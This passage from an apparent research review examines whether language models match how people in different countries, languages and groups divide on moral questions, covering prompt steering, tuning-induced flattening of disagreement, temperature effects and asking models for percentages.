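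The researchers measured how far each answer was from the distribution of people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this with the distance for the model's default answer in English. A positive number in this table means that the prompt brought the model closer to people in the country, or, in the first row, to speakers of the language:

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
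|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from…" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from…" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from… would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for an estimate worked better than asking for an imitation for three of the four models, and Claude did equally well with both. Gemini's best figure is less certain than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of those questions. Merely mentioning where the user is from had little effect on most of the models. That may be reasonable, since a Kenyan who asks for moral advice hasn't asked what most Kenyans think.

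GPT-5.4's average distance fell by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270, but the remaining distance doesn't by itself show that the model lacks knowledge about these countries. The study's 21,008 answers work out to one per model, question, country and prompt, and a single answer can't match a divided population. On a yes-or-no question that splits people 60–40, switching from the minority answer to the majority one reduces the distance from 0.60 to 0.40, and no single answer can get closer. On a question with four ordered answers that 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of people choose, the best single answer is 0.27 away.

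The estimates improved most for Jordan, Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. GPT-5.4's estimates improved by an average of 0.114 for the three Arabic-speaking countries, but only 0.025 for the United States, 0.018 for French-speaking Canadians and 0.010 for Great Britain. Qwen's estimates for these last three groups were worse than its default answers.

Steering also helped most on religion. GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on questions about religion and science and 0.076 on those about morality and general outlook. It correctly placed Arabic-speaking countries well above the world average in religiosity, and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it. The models did worse on trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the high level of trust in China.

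This is good evidence that current models know the large, famous differences between societies and can use that knowledge when a prompt asks for it. They are less reliable about differences that outsiders seldom discuss. This suggests that naming a country should improve predictions of moral judgments more for an act that its main religion is known to forbid than for, say, bribing an official. However, Wedgwood and colleagues don't report separate results for these acts.

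Models made for a particular language have not done better at estimating people's answers. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais on Arabic, YandexGPT on Russian and Airavata on Hindi, and none of them beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Jais's estimates were slightly worse than the default baseline. However, the Jais and YandexGPT models had only 8 billion parameters, so their weaker general ability may have outweighed any advantage in local knowledge.

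### Asking in another language

The language of a question is a crude substitute for a country. A question in Russian might draw out the views of Russian speakers, since they write most Russian text. But a question in Arabic could come from an Egyptian, a Jordanian or a Moroccan, and many people in Kenya and Nigeria answer surveys in English.

Vicario and colleagues tested the idea directly on moral questions. They asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable each of 13 acts from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart was, including divorce, tax cheating and the death penalty. They asked ten times in each language the surveys used. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of questionnaires in each language.

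The model's answers did vary with the language, but they fit English-speaking and Western European countries best. They also reduced the differences between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world, while the differences within each group stayed the same or grew slightly. Some of this follows from the method. In Kenya, 86% of the questionnaires were in English, so the model's score for Kenya is mostly its score in English, and it could be poor even if the model can predict Kenyans' views exactly.

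The errors depended on the kind of act:

- On bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims, the model was stricter than people almost everywhere. Its answers were close to "never justifiable" in nearly every language.
- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers stayed within the range typical of WEIRD countries.
- On political violence, it was generally more lenient than people, and its answers varied more between countries than theirs did.

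The paper is inconsistent about whether the model was stricter or more lenient than people outside the West on sexual and medical acts. In the results section, Vicario and colleagues interpret negative deviations to mean that the model was stricter than local people on these acts but more lenient on suicide, prostitution and the death penalty. The appendix defines a deviation as the survey average minus the model's average, so a negative number means the model was more lenient in both cases. The paper also reports that people in WEIRD countries accept the sexual and medical acts more than others do, and that the model's answers cluster in the WEIRD range. GPT-4o-mini was therefore probably more accepting of acts like homosexuality and divorce than people outside the West, even when it answered in their languages.

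Two other studies found that changing the language doesn't remove the skew. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire in eight languages. The scores changed with the language, so the models weren't simply translating English answers. But in the six languages with enough human data to compare, the models matched people most closely and consistently in English, and less closely in Arabic and Japanese. Wu and Piper compared the morals that people and models drew from stories in 14 pairs of languages and cultures. The morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini were similar in meaning to people's, and human raters preferred them, but they varied much less between languages and drew on a narrower set of values.

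Changing the language of a prompt can shift different models in different directions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts in English and in users' own languages, naming the user's country in both. In the local language, Claude became more collectivist, while Gemini tended to favor personal autonomy more. Another model's answers depended on the user's stated country and not on the language. A company that translates its product into Hindi therefore can't assume that the model's moral judgments will move toward those of Hindi speakers.

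### Whether English has an advantage

The largest multilingual test found no general advantage for English. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) used the Moral Machine, a website that had collected about 40 million decisions from volunteers about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They wrote 460 such dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate and gave them to 19 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama.

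Six rates describe each model and each population: how often it spared humans over animals, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. The distance between a model's rates and people's can range from 0 to 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, had an average distance below 0.6, which is equivalent to missing each rate by about 25 percentage points. For most models, the distance had no significant relation to how many people speak a language.

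Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, found the opposite with more ordinary moral questions. They tested 13 open models, the newest of which were versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. One of their datasets has moral judgments that native speakers of six languages gave in their own language, so the comparison doesn't depend on translated questions or on American verdicts. They scored the models with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Here are the results beside the distances that Jin and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 70B:

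| Language | Match with native speakers' verdicts (higher is better) | Distance from people on car dilemmas (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Russian | 0.57 | – |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.51 |

English has the best score in one study and the second-worst of five in the other. The car dilemmas are a weaker test of the idea that models do better where they have more training text, because the number of speakers a language has is a poor guide to how much text exists in it. Hindi has far more speakers than German but much less text online. The dilemmas also cover a narrow range of moral judgments, so a model can match people's preference for sparing the young without being able to predict what they think about lying to a parent.

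The low score for Hindi also calls for some caution. On an evenly split set of yes-or-no items, a model that always gave the same verdict would score 0.33. A score of 0.32 could therefore mean that the models handled the task badly in Hindi, rather than that their verdicts reflected Western views. Native speakers of some languages may also have disagreed more among themselves, which would make the majority verdict harder to predict.

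Farid and colleagues tried to separate language ability from moral outlook by examining the reasoning that Qwen3.5 27B, their best model, wrote before its verdicts. Another model classified the ethical theory behind each explanation. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall consequences, was the most common theory in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties was more common. The verdicts changed more between languages than the reasoning did. If the model were switching to each community's outlook, its reasons should have changed too. Stated reasons are weaker evidence than verdicts, but this result fits other findings that changing the language changes the answer without reliably bringing it closer to local opinion.

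### Naming a group within a country

Steering models toward groups of Americans has helped less than steering them toward distant countries. Santurkar and colleagues chose 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA and tried to make their nine models answer as members of 22 groups, such as Republicans, Jewish people and Southerners. They identified the group in the prompt with an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography or an instruction to pretend to be a member.

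Most of the models fit the groups somewhat better after steering. But the fit usually improved by about the same amount for every group, and none of the disparities in fit between groups disappeared.

Even these modest gains are probably overstated. For each question, the researchers counted only whichever of the three prompts came closest to the group's real answers. Suppose the three prompts miss by 10, 20 and 30 percentage points for reasons that have nothing to do with the group. The average miss is 20 points, but only the miss of 10 counts toward the score. Someone using a model in place of a survey can't choose the best prompt this way, because they don't have the real answers. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and the tests on countries suggest that later models respond better to such prompts.

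*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) suggests why naming a group can produce a stereotype. People writing online seldom say which groups they belong to, so a text containing the words "a blind person" may well be by someone who can see. A model asked to speak as a blind person may therefore draw on what other people write about blind people. The same reasoning would apply to English text about Russians.

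To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 participants and studied 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then told GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna 7B to speak from the perspective of each group, and measured whether the replies were closer to the group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

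When asked what it is like to be a member of a particular group in America, the models often sounded more like outsiders imitating members than like members themselves. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so most text that mentions it comes from others. On political topics, the problem largely disappeared for White people but remained for the other two groups. For example, when asked for a visually impaired person's view of immigration, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border.

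These questions were about experience and politics rather than the morality of particular acts, and the effect depended heavily on the task. When the researchers asked whether a message was offensive, naming an identity made little difference to people's or the models' answers, and the researchers found no misportrayal. Moral judgments could resemble either case. Naming an identity in the prompt is riskier for a question about abortion, where groups may differ, than for one about stealing from a friend.

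The models also gave less varied answers than the people they were imitating. Over 100 replies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only about three of the five positions on the scale. The method may explain part of that difference, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed all the models' answers, and a single rater is likely to be more consistent than 100 people. But the models' replies varied less in wording and meaning too. Raising the temperature didn't fix this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

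Replacing the label with a name was more promising. Prompts that used names common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, often produced answers closer to those of Black participants than prompts that said "Black man" did. This may be because a name is more likely than a label to appear beside text that a member of the group wrote. Names helped less for White participants, and they can't help with groups that a name doesn't reveal, such as people with impaired vision and non-binary people. The models misportrayed both of these groups on both kinds of question.

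## Whether models turn human disagreement into a single verdict

A model told to imitate a group tends to give less varied answers than the group's members do. This loss of variety can also affect a model's default answers, and evidence of this is the main support for the view that models should predict how people's judgments are divided.

### Everyday dilemmas from a forum

Russo and colleagues tested whether models turn human disagreement into a single verdict, using their Moral Dilemma Dataset, which pairs 1,618 conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole with 51,776 judgments by commenters. In one conflict, a 15-year-old boy whose mother has died keeps questioning his father about plans to meet friends, and the father scolds him for being controlling.

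Commenters on the forum can choose from five verdicts, including that everyone was in the wrong or that nobody was. The researchers kept only comments that found the poster in the wrong or not in the wrong, and treated these verdicts as "unacceptable" and "acceptable". They report that these comments made up 98.6% of the total. They measured how judgments divide among Reddit users, who are mainly young North American men, and especially among those comfortable sharing personal experiences in public. A model that matched these commenters perfectly could still be wrong about Americans in general.

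The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, o1, o3-mini, three Claude 3 and 3.5 models, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Qwen 1.5 72B and DBRX. They prompted each model to act as an impartial moral evaluator, call the main person's behavior acceptable or unacceptable, and explain why. For each dilemma, they compared the share of "acceptable" answers from each model with the share from commenters.

The best single models, all from OpenAI, missed the human share by about 0.25 on average, and the closest of them, o1, missed by 0.23. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus missed by 0.29. A panel, in which a randomly chosen model gave each answer, did better than any single model, missing by 0.22. Telling the model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender didn't help, and neither did adding a political leaning inferred from the commenters' other activity.

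The gaps were small where more than 90% of commenters agreed, and they grew as agreement fell. On dilemmas that split commenters almost evenly, the gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.30 for the panel. On many of these dilemmas, the models gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

### What a gap of 0.25 means

Three simple rules help in interpreting these numbers. One always gives the majority verdict. Another answers "acceptable" half the time on every dilemma, which takes no moral knowledge at all. The last gives the majority verdict 84% of the time. These are their gaps at five consensus levels:

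| Consensus level | Always the majority verdict | Always 50–50 | Always 84–16 for the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Russo and colleagues report almost the same number of dilemmas in each of the five consensus ranges, so the averages in the last row approximate each rule's score on their dataset. The best single models therefore did about as well, on average, as a rule that always predicts an even split.

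The models' errors grew as people disagreed more, as expected if a model always gives the majority verdict. If a model answered at random, 50–50, its errors would shrink as disagreement increased. Average error alone can't distinguish these two cases, so errors have to be compared across levels of consensus.

The models did not flatten disagreement completely, though. On an evenly split dilemma, a gap of 0.34 means the model gave one verdict about 84% of the time on average. A model that gave the majority verdict 84% of the time on every dilemma would have an average gap of only 0.14. The models' larger gap suggests they also favored the less common verdict on a fair number of dilemmas.

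Sampling error can't explain a gap of 0.34, because the sampling floor for an even split with about 32 judgments is about 0.10. Two real groups of commenters might differ by more than 0.10, since commenters can read earlier replies. But they would have to influence one another strongly to differ by 0.34.

A more serious problem is that people and models judged different texts. Commenters read the original posts, while the models read retellings by GPT-4o mini, which may have dropped details that mattered. The retellings are also in the third person, and it's sometimes unclear whose behavior the model should judge. In one, a 20-year-old supervisor writes up her 16-year-old sister, a new cashier, for breaking a rule she didn't know about, and either sister could be the "main actor". Models probably didn't judge the wrong person often, though, because their judgments weren't far off where commenters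 agreed.

### A narrower range of reasons

Russo and colleagues also compared the moral values in the models' and commenters' explanations. They used a model to extract 3,783 value expressions, which they grouped into 60 values, such as honesty and privacy. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for the commenters' ten most common. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy ranked first for both groups, but it made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'.

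Part of this difference comes from comparing many writers with a few. Each dilemma had about 32 commenters with their own vocabularies and experiences, while a model answered the same request for a "concise explanation" each time. A single commenter who explained the same judgment 32 times would also repeat himself. But the narrowing also appears across models. Machidon and colleagues found that leading models' reasons overlapped much more than annotators' reasons did.

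A model may also recognize a value that it leaves out of its explanation. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should cover. On 100 of them, open-ended answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 68% and 72% against these checklists. When asked to write their own checklists, the models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. In a comparison of 11 models on another 100 dilemmas, 5,748 points appeared only in a model's checklist and 2,542 only in a philosopher's.

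The test seems too lenient to rank models, because the old and small Mistral 7B scored 86%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it weakens the idea that models cite few values because they cannot identify the others. It is much weaker evidence about how well models predict people's judgments, since a model could list every consideration that bears on a dilemma without being able to estimate how many people find each one decisive.

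### "Correct answers" in GPT-3.5

Psychologists saw a model flatten disagreement before the Moral Dilemma Dataset existed, when they tried using one in place of human participants. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran 14 published studies on GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), collecting about 1,000 answers for each. They couldn't carry out their planned analysis for six of the studies because the model gave almost the same answer to a key question every time. They called this the "correct answer" effect because the model responded as if a matter of opinion had one right answer.

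The question in one of the six studies was whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. In an earlier replication, 83% of 6,842 people said no. GPT-3.5 answered no in all 1,030 runs. Park and colleagues then told the model to answer as people with random combinations of age, race, religion and education, and it still answered no in all 982 runs.

Another study described a company chairman whose decision has a helpful side effect, and asked how much praise he deserves. Over 99% of the model's answers were "a lot of praise", which only 1% of people chose. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, 96% of its answers were "no praise". So even when a model gives the same answer almost every time, it may not have a stable moral view, and its answer may not even depend on the act. The trolley answer stayed the same after this reversal, as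 did most of the others.

### Kidneys and self-driving cars

Later models showed less disagreement than people about who should receive a scarce organ. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked people and models to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 such choices, people picked the less popular patient 17.31% of the time. For the eight models with reported figures, the rate ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B (about 2 of its 840 answers) to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

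Some of these models disagreed with most people about patients with dependents, so the low rates mean that a model rarely departed from its usual choice, even when that choice was unpopular. The researchers saw the same thing with scenarios that earlier work had found controversial. Over 90% of people chose the same patient when that patient was better off on every attribute, and the models did too. When the attributes conflicted, most models often chose the patient that most people had rejected.

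People could also choose to flip a coin. The models seldom did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose the coin most often, chose it much less than people did. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. This reluctance to choose the coin is a separate shortcoming from flattening, because a population can split evenly while each of its members is certain, and a model that always flipped the coin would also represent that population badly.

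Language models can exaggerate human preferences in dilemmas about self-driving cars. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 between 10,000 and 50,000 of these dilemmas each. GPT-4 shared most human preferences but more strongly favored saving humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and people who cross legally. The strength of a preference is roughly the share of decisions that spare one kind of character minus the share that spare the other. In the larger experiment described earlier, the preference for humans over animals was 0.6 in people, a split of about 80–20, and above 0.9 in GPT-4, a split of more than 95–5.

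This is weaker evidence of flattening than the other studies provide. Each figure is an average over thousands of dilemmas, so it doesn't show how divided people or models were about any one of them. The results also depend on the prompt. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 preferred to save fewer people, the opposite of what Takemoto found. It suggests that Takemoto's prompt may have influenced the model by asking which outcome was "better for autonomous driving".

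### How tuning can turn 60–40 into 92–8

Human-feedback tuning rewards the replies that raters prefer and usually penalizes the model for moving away from how it answered before tuning. The penalty is the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability), multiplied by a number called β. A small β lets the model change a lot when that increases the reward.

Suppose that training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty. Moving a little probability from one answer to another then can't improve the total, which requires that reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives:

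new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two answers, it cancels out of the odds, meaning the probability of one answer divided by that of the other:

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward ÷ β)

If a model calls an act acceptable 60% of the time before tuning, the odds are 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. If the reward for "acceptable" is 2β higher than for "unacceptable", tuning multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. The new odds are about 11, so the tuned model calls the act acceptable about 92% of the time.

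A modest majority of raters can produce a difference of that size. Developers commonly assume that the odds of raters preferring one reply to another equal exp(difference in reward). If 60% of raters prefer "acceptable", the difference is ln(1.5), or about 0.41, which is about 2β when β is 0.2. If 60% of the original answers are also "acceptable", the tuned model gives that answer 92% of the time.

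According to the formula, tuning preserves the split between two answers if they earn the same reward. This may be common, since Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected replies in standard tuning data usually expressed similar values. Real training also differs from the formula because it scores whole replies instead of bare verdicts, stops before reaching the ideal balance the formula assumes, and includes other stages. The formula therefore shows how tuning can flatten disagreement, but it can't tell us how much of the flattening in a given model came from tuning. The near-certain answers of OpenAI's heavily tuned text-davinci-003 are consistent with this effect.

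### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore the split

Tuning concentrates probability on one answer, and one way to spread it out again is to raise the temperature. With one-letter answers, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power of 1/T. At temperature 2, odds of 9 (a 90–10 split) become √9, or 3 (a 75–25 split).

The trouble is that different questions need different temperatures. This table applies the same tuning, with a reward advantage of 2β for the first answer, to four questions:

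| Split before tuning | Split after tuning | Temperature that restores the original |
|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 98.5–1.5 | 1.9 |
| 60–40 | 92–8 | 5.9 |
| 50–50 | 88–12 | None, however high |
| 40–60 | 83–17 | None |

A temperature of 5.9 would fix the split on the second question but turn the first into 67–33, understating a lopsided majority. In the last row, raters preferred the less common answer, and tuning made it the more common one. Changing the temperature can't undo that because it never changes which answer is most likely. Choosing the right temperature for each question would also require knowing the original split, which is what the researcher wants to predict.

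Temperature also affects every word the model writes, and GPT-4's replies turned into nonsense before they became as varied as people's. When a model reasons before it answers, most of the variation has to come from the reasoning, so the temperature may have no simple relation to how the final answers split.

Moderate increases in temperature reduce the gap. When Russo and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, GPT-4o mini's average gap fell from 0.34 to 0.25, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.41 to 0.29. The main results above already include this improvement because they use a temperature of 1.

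### Models from late 2025 and 2026

More recent models seem at least as decisive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, on 302 ambiguous dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. Each model answered every dilemma 60 times, with varied wording and both orders of the options. Most companies' newer models chose the rule-breaking option less often than their older ones, typically less than a quarter of the time.

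Some of this change may be an improvement. A model that always picks the first option will choose each action half the time when researchers average over both orders, so it looks undecided even though only the order determines its choice. If newer models are less sensitive to order, they will look more decisive for that reason alone.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people, mostly young Europeans, about 20 of the dilemmas. They classified each set of answers as favoring the rule, favoring breaking it, or divided (between 40% and 60% on each side). Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers fell into the same category as people's on half of the dilemmas, and GPT-4o mini's on 65%. The test was small, and Sauter and Schirmer don't report how far the percentages on each side differed between models and people.

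*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5 397B on 100 scenarios, three times each, with and without written reasoning. The verdict varied across the three runs on 0 to 7 scenarios, depending on the model and setting. A model that chose between two verdicts with 60–40 odds would give the same one three times in a row only 28% of the time. Three of the models ran at temperature 0, where repetition is expected, but Claude and GPT-5.5 didn't.

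Many of the scenarios may have been easy, and Madur didn't collect human judgments. But the models disagreed with one another on 21 scenarios, most of which philosophers dispute. A model whose verdict varied on at most 7 scenarios must have given the same verdict each time on at least 14 of those 21. The disagreement was mainly between models rather than within them, which may explain why Russo and colleagues' panel did better than any single model.

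The closest evidence that errors grow with human disagreement in models from this period comes from a study of emotions. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares models with people who labeled the emotions in short texts. GPT-5.4 mini's distance from the human labels rose from 0.448 where annotators fully agreed to 0.654 where they fully disagreed, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.537 to 0.644. The distances were large even where people agreed, so turning disagreement into a single verdict can't be the only problem.

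Larger models come closer to human preferences on the self-driving car dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model versions with up to an estimated trillion parameters. Making a model ten times larger reduced its distance from human preferences by about 21%. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. These results are again averages over many dilemmas, so a model could improve on this measure while still giving a single verdict on each dilemma.

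### Giving advice and predicting people

Arguably, none of this is a fault. An adviser should give the best answer available, and should give the same answer when the facts are the same. A doctor shouldn't recommend surgery to 60% of identical patients because 60% of doctors would recommend it. A person who answered one of Russo and colleagues' dilemmas 32 times would probably also give the same verdict each time.

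This objection is right about verdicts, and it applies to most of the studies above. Russo and colleagues asked for an impartial judgment of the act, so they got default answers rather than estimates of how people divide. The gap of 0.34 is therefore an error only if someone treats the model's repeated verdicts as such an estimate, as researchers do when they replace survey respondents with a model.

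Dickerson and colleagues defend their comparison on similar grounds. They write that a hospital or company may put the same question to one system many times, so the spread of its answers matters even though they don't treat the model as a population. This is a reason to care about the missing disagreement, but it doesn't show whether a split among people should guide the decision.

The objection also depends on the assumption that a consistent answer is a considered one. GPT-3.5 answered the question about the chairman consistently within each version, but its answer reversed when the order of the options was reversed. Before treating a consistent verdict as a model's best judgment, a researcher should at least check that it stays the same when the options are reordered.

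A model could also give both a verdict and an estimate, telling the boy that he was wrong to question his father so insistently but that about half of the people who heard the story would disagree. Russo and colleagues point out that most users see only one reply, so varying the verdict between replies wouldn't show them that people are divided. They suggest presenting several views in a single answer. Their remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, instead gives the model a different set of values for each reply and still prompts it for a verdict.

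## Whether a model can be made to predict the distribution of judgments

A model that gives the same verdict every time may still have learned what share of people would give each verdict. The easiest way to find out is to ask it for percentages, which takes one prompt and no human data. Varying the values that the model reasons from takes more work, and retraining it on survey results takes the most.

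### Asking for percentages

Meister and colleagues told each model a biased coin's probability of landing heads and then asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds. The models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages.

The pattern was similar for real opinions. Meister and colleagues asked models how groups such as Democrats, or the people of a particular country, would answer survey questions. They also asked how likely groups of Americans would be to read certain books. These are the average distances from people's answers, measured as half the summed differences, so lower is better:

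| | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Assigning every option equal probability would score 0.363, so the token probabilities did worse than an uninformed guess. Studies that relied on token probabilities from tuned models have therefore probably underestimated what those models had learned about people. The lists of 30 answers have some unavoidable error, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

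Meister and colleagues also had crowdworkers guess the percentages for the American questions. Their guesses were off by 0.250 on average, and GPT-4's by 0.204. Meister and colleagues consider beating crowdworkers a low bar, because people are bad at predicting their political opponents' opinions and nobody would replace a survey with crowdworkers' guesses. The result is more encouraging for pilot studies, where the alternative is often the researcher's own guess.

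Ni and colleagues compared asking models to state percentages with sampling their answers repeatedly, in 120 pairs of otherwise identical setups. The stated percentages were closer to the human shares in 92.5% of the pairs on randomly chosen items and in 98.3% on items that divided people. The tasks were detecting hate speech, labeling emotions and choosing the better of two chatbot replies, so none of the items was a moral dilemma.

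The design of the comparison favored percentages over repeated sampling. For sampling, Ni and colleagues asked the model which label most people would choose and counted ten replies. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would give the majority label all ten times and so miss the minority entirely. Sampling did predict the majority label better in most of the comparisons.

Stated percentages also remained inaccurate where people disagreed. On the divided items, at least a third of annotators took the minority side, so a rule that always answers 50–50 could never be off by more than 0.17. Averaged over model sizes, the stated percentages were off by between 0.19 and 0.29, depending on the task and prompt. The models weren't told that the researchers had picked divisive items, but they evidently didn't identify them as divisive.

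Training a model to reason toward a single checkable answer seems to make it worse at predicting how people's judgments divide. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with ordinary tuned models of the same sizes. On the divided items, the reasoning models were closer to the human shares in only 18% of 50 comparisons, though they were closer in 62% on the random items. In a small sample of replies, those from the reasoning models usually focused on the written labeling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them alike, while those from the ordinary models gave more weight to differences in annotators' backgrounds.

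Reasoning itself may not be the problem, since asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their percentages in 70% of comparisons on the divided items. The leading models of late 2026 have had much more training of both kinds than DeepSeek-R1, so this comparison needs repeating on them, preferably with moral dilemmas.

### What tuning adds and what it removes

The broadest test of stated percentages comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, who combined 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion polls to economic choices and moral dilemmas. They tested 45 models, asking the tuned ones for percentages and reading token probabilities from the base models. The score is:

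score = 100 × (1 − the model's distance from people ÷ the distance of equal odds from people)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every answer equal odds scores 0 on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.6 and DeepSeek-R1 with 34.5. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning made little difference. Across eight models, scores correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, so today's stronger models would probably score higher.

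Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered the score on the most divided questions. They measured division by entropy, scaled from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when the answers split evenly. Tuning stopped helping at about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76–24.

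The base models' advantage may come partly from spreading their answers evenly, though it seems to show that they capture disagreement and that tuning destroys it. A base model that gives every answer nearly equal probability will score well wherever people are divided, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues pointed out about OpinionQA. The scoring doesn't prevent this, because Hu and colleagues divide by each dataset's average distance instead of each question's. If equal odds miss by 0.30 on average in a dataset but by only 0.05 on one divided question, equal odds score 83 on that question.

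Researchers would like to combine a tuned model's ability to follow instructions with the spread of a base model's judgments. Hu and colleagues name two possible approaches. One averages a model's parameters from before and after tuning. The other, from 2026, makes a model follow the role described in its prompt more closely and its default assistant persona less. None of the 45 models they tested uses either approach. A method that only restored the base model's spread would also restore its lack of information about particular populations.

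Centaur, the version of Llama trained on psychology experiments, scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the Llama 3.1 70B base model and 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version. Centaur kept more of the base model's spread, which helped on divided questions, but the ordinary version scored higher overall because it did much better where people agreed.

### Varying the values in the prompt

Russo and colleagues try to recover disagreement about moral dilemmas by having the model reason from different values each time. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, has four steps:

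1. A classifier extracts the values from commenters' explanations. The share of mentions that each of the 60 values receives gives its overall frequency, such as 5.5% for autonomy.
2. Each topic gets its own set of frequencies, since people may bring up different values about different kinds of conflict.
3. For each dilemma, the method draws as many value profiles as there are human judgments. A profile might be honesty with a weight of 0.5, care with 0.3 and privacy with 0.2.
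4. Each profile goes into a separate prompt, and the model judges the act in light of it. The share of "acceptable" verdicts is the prediction.

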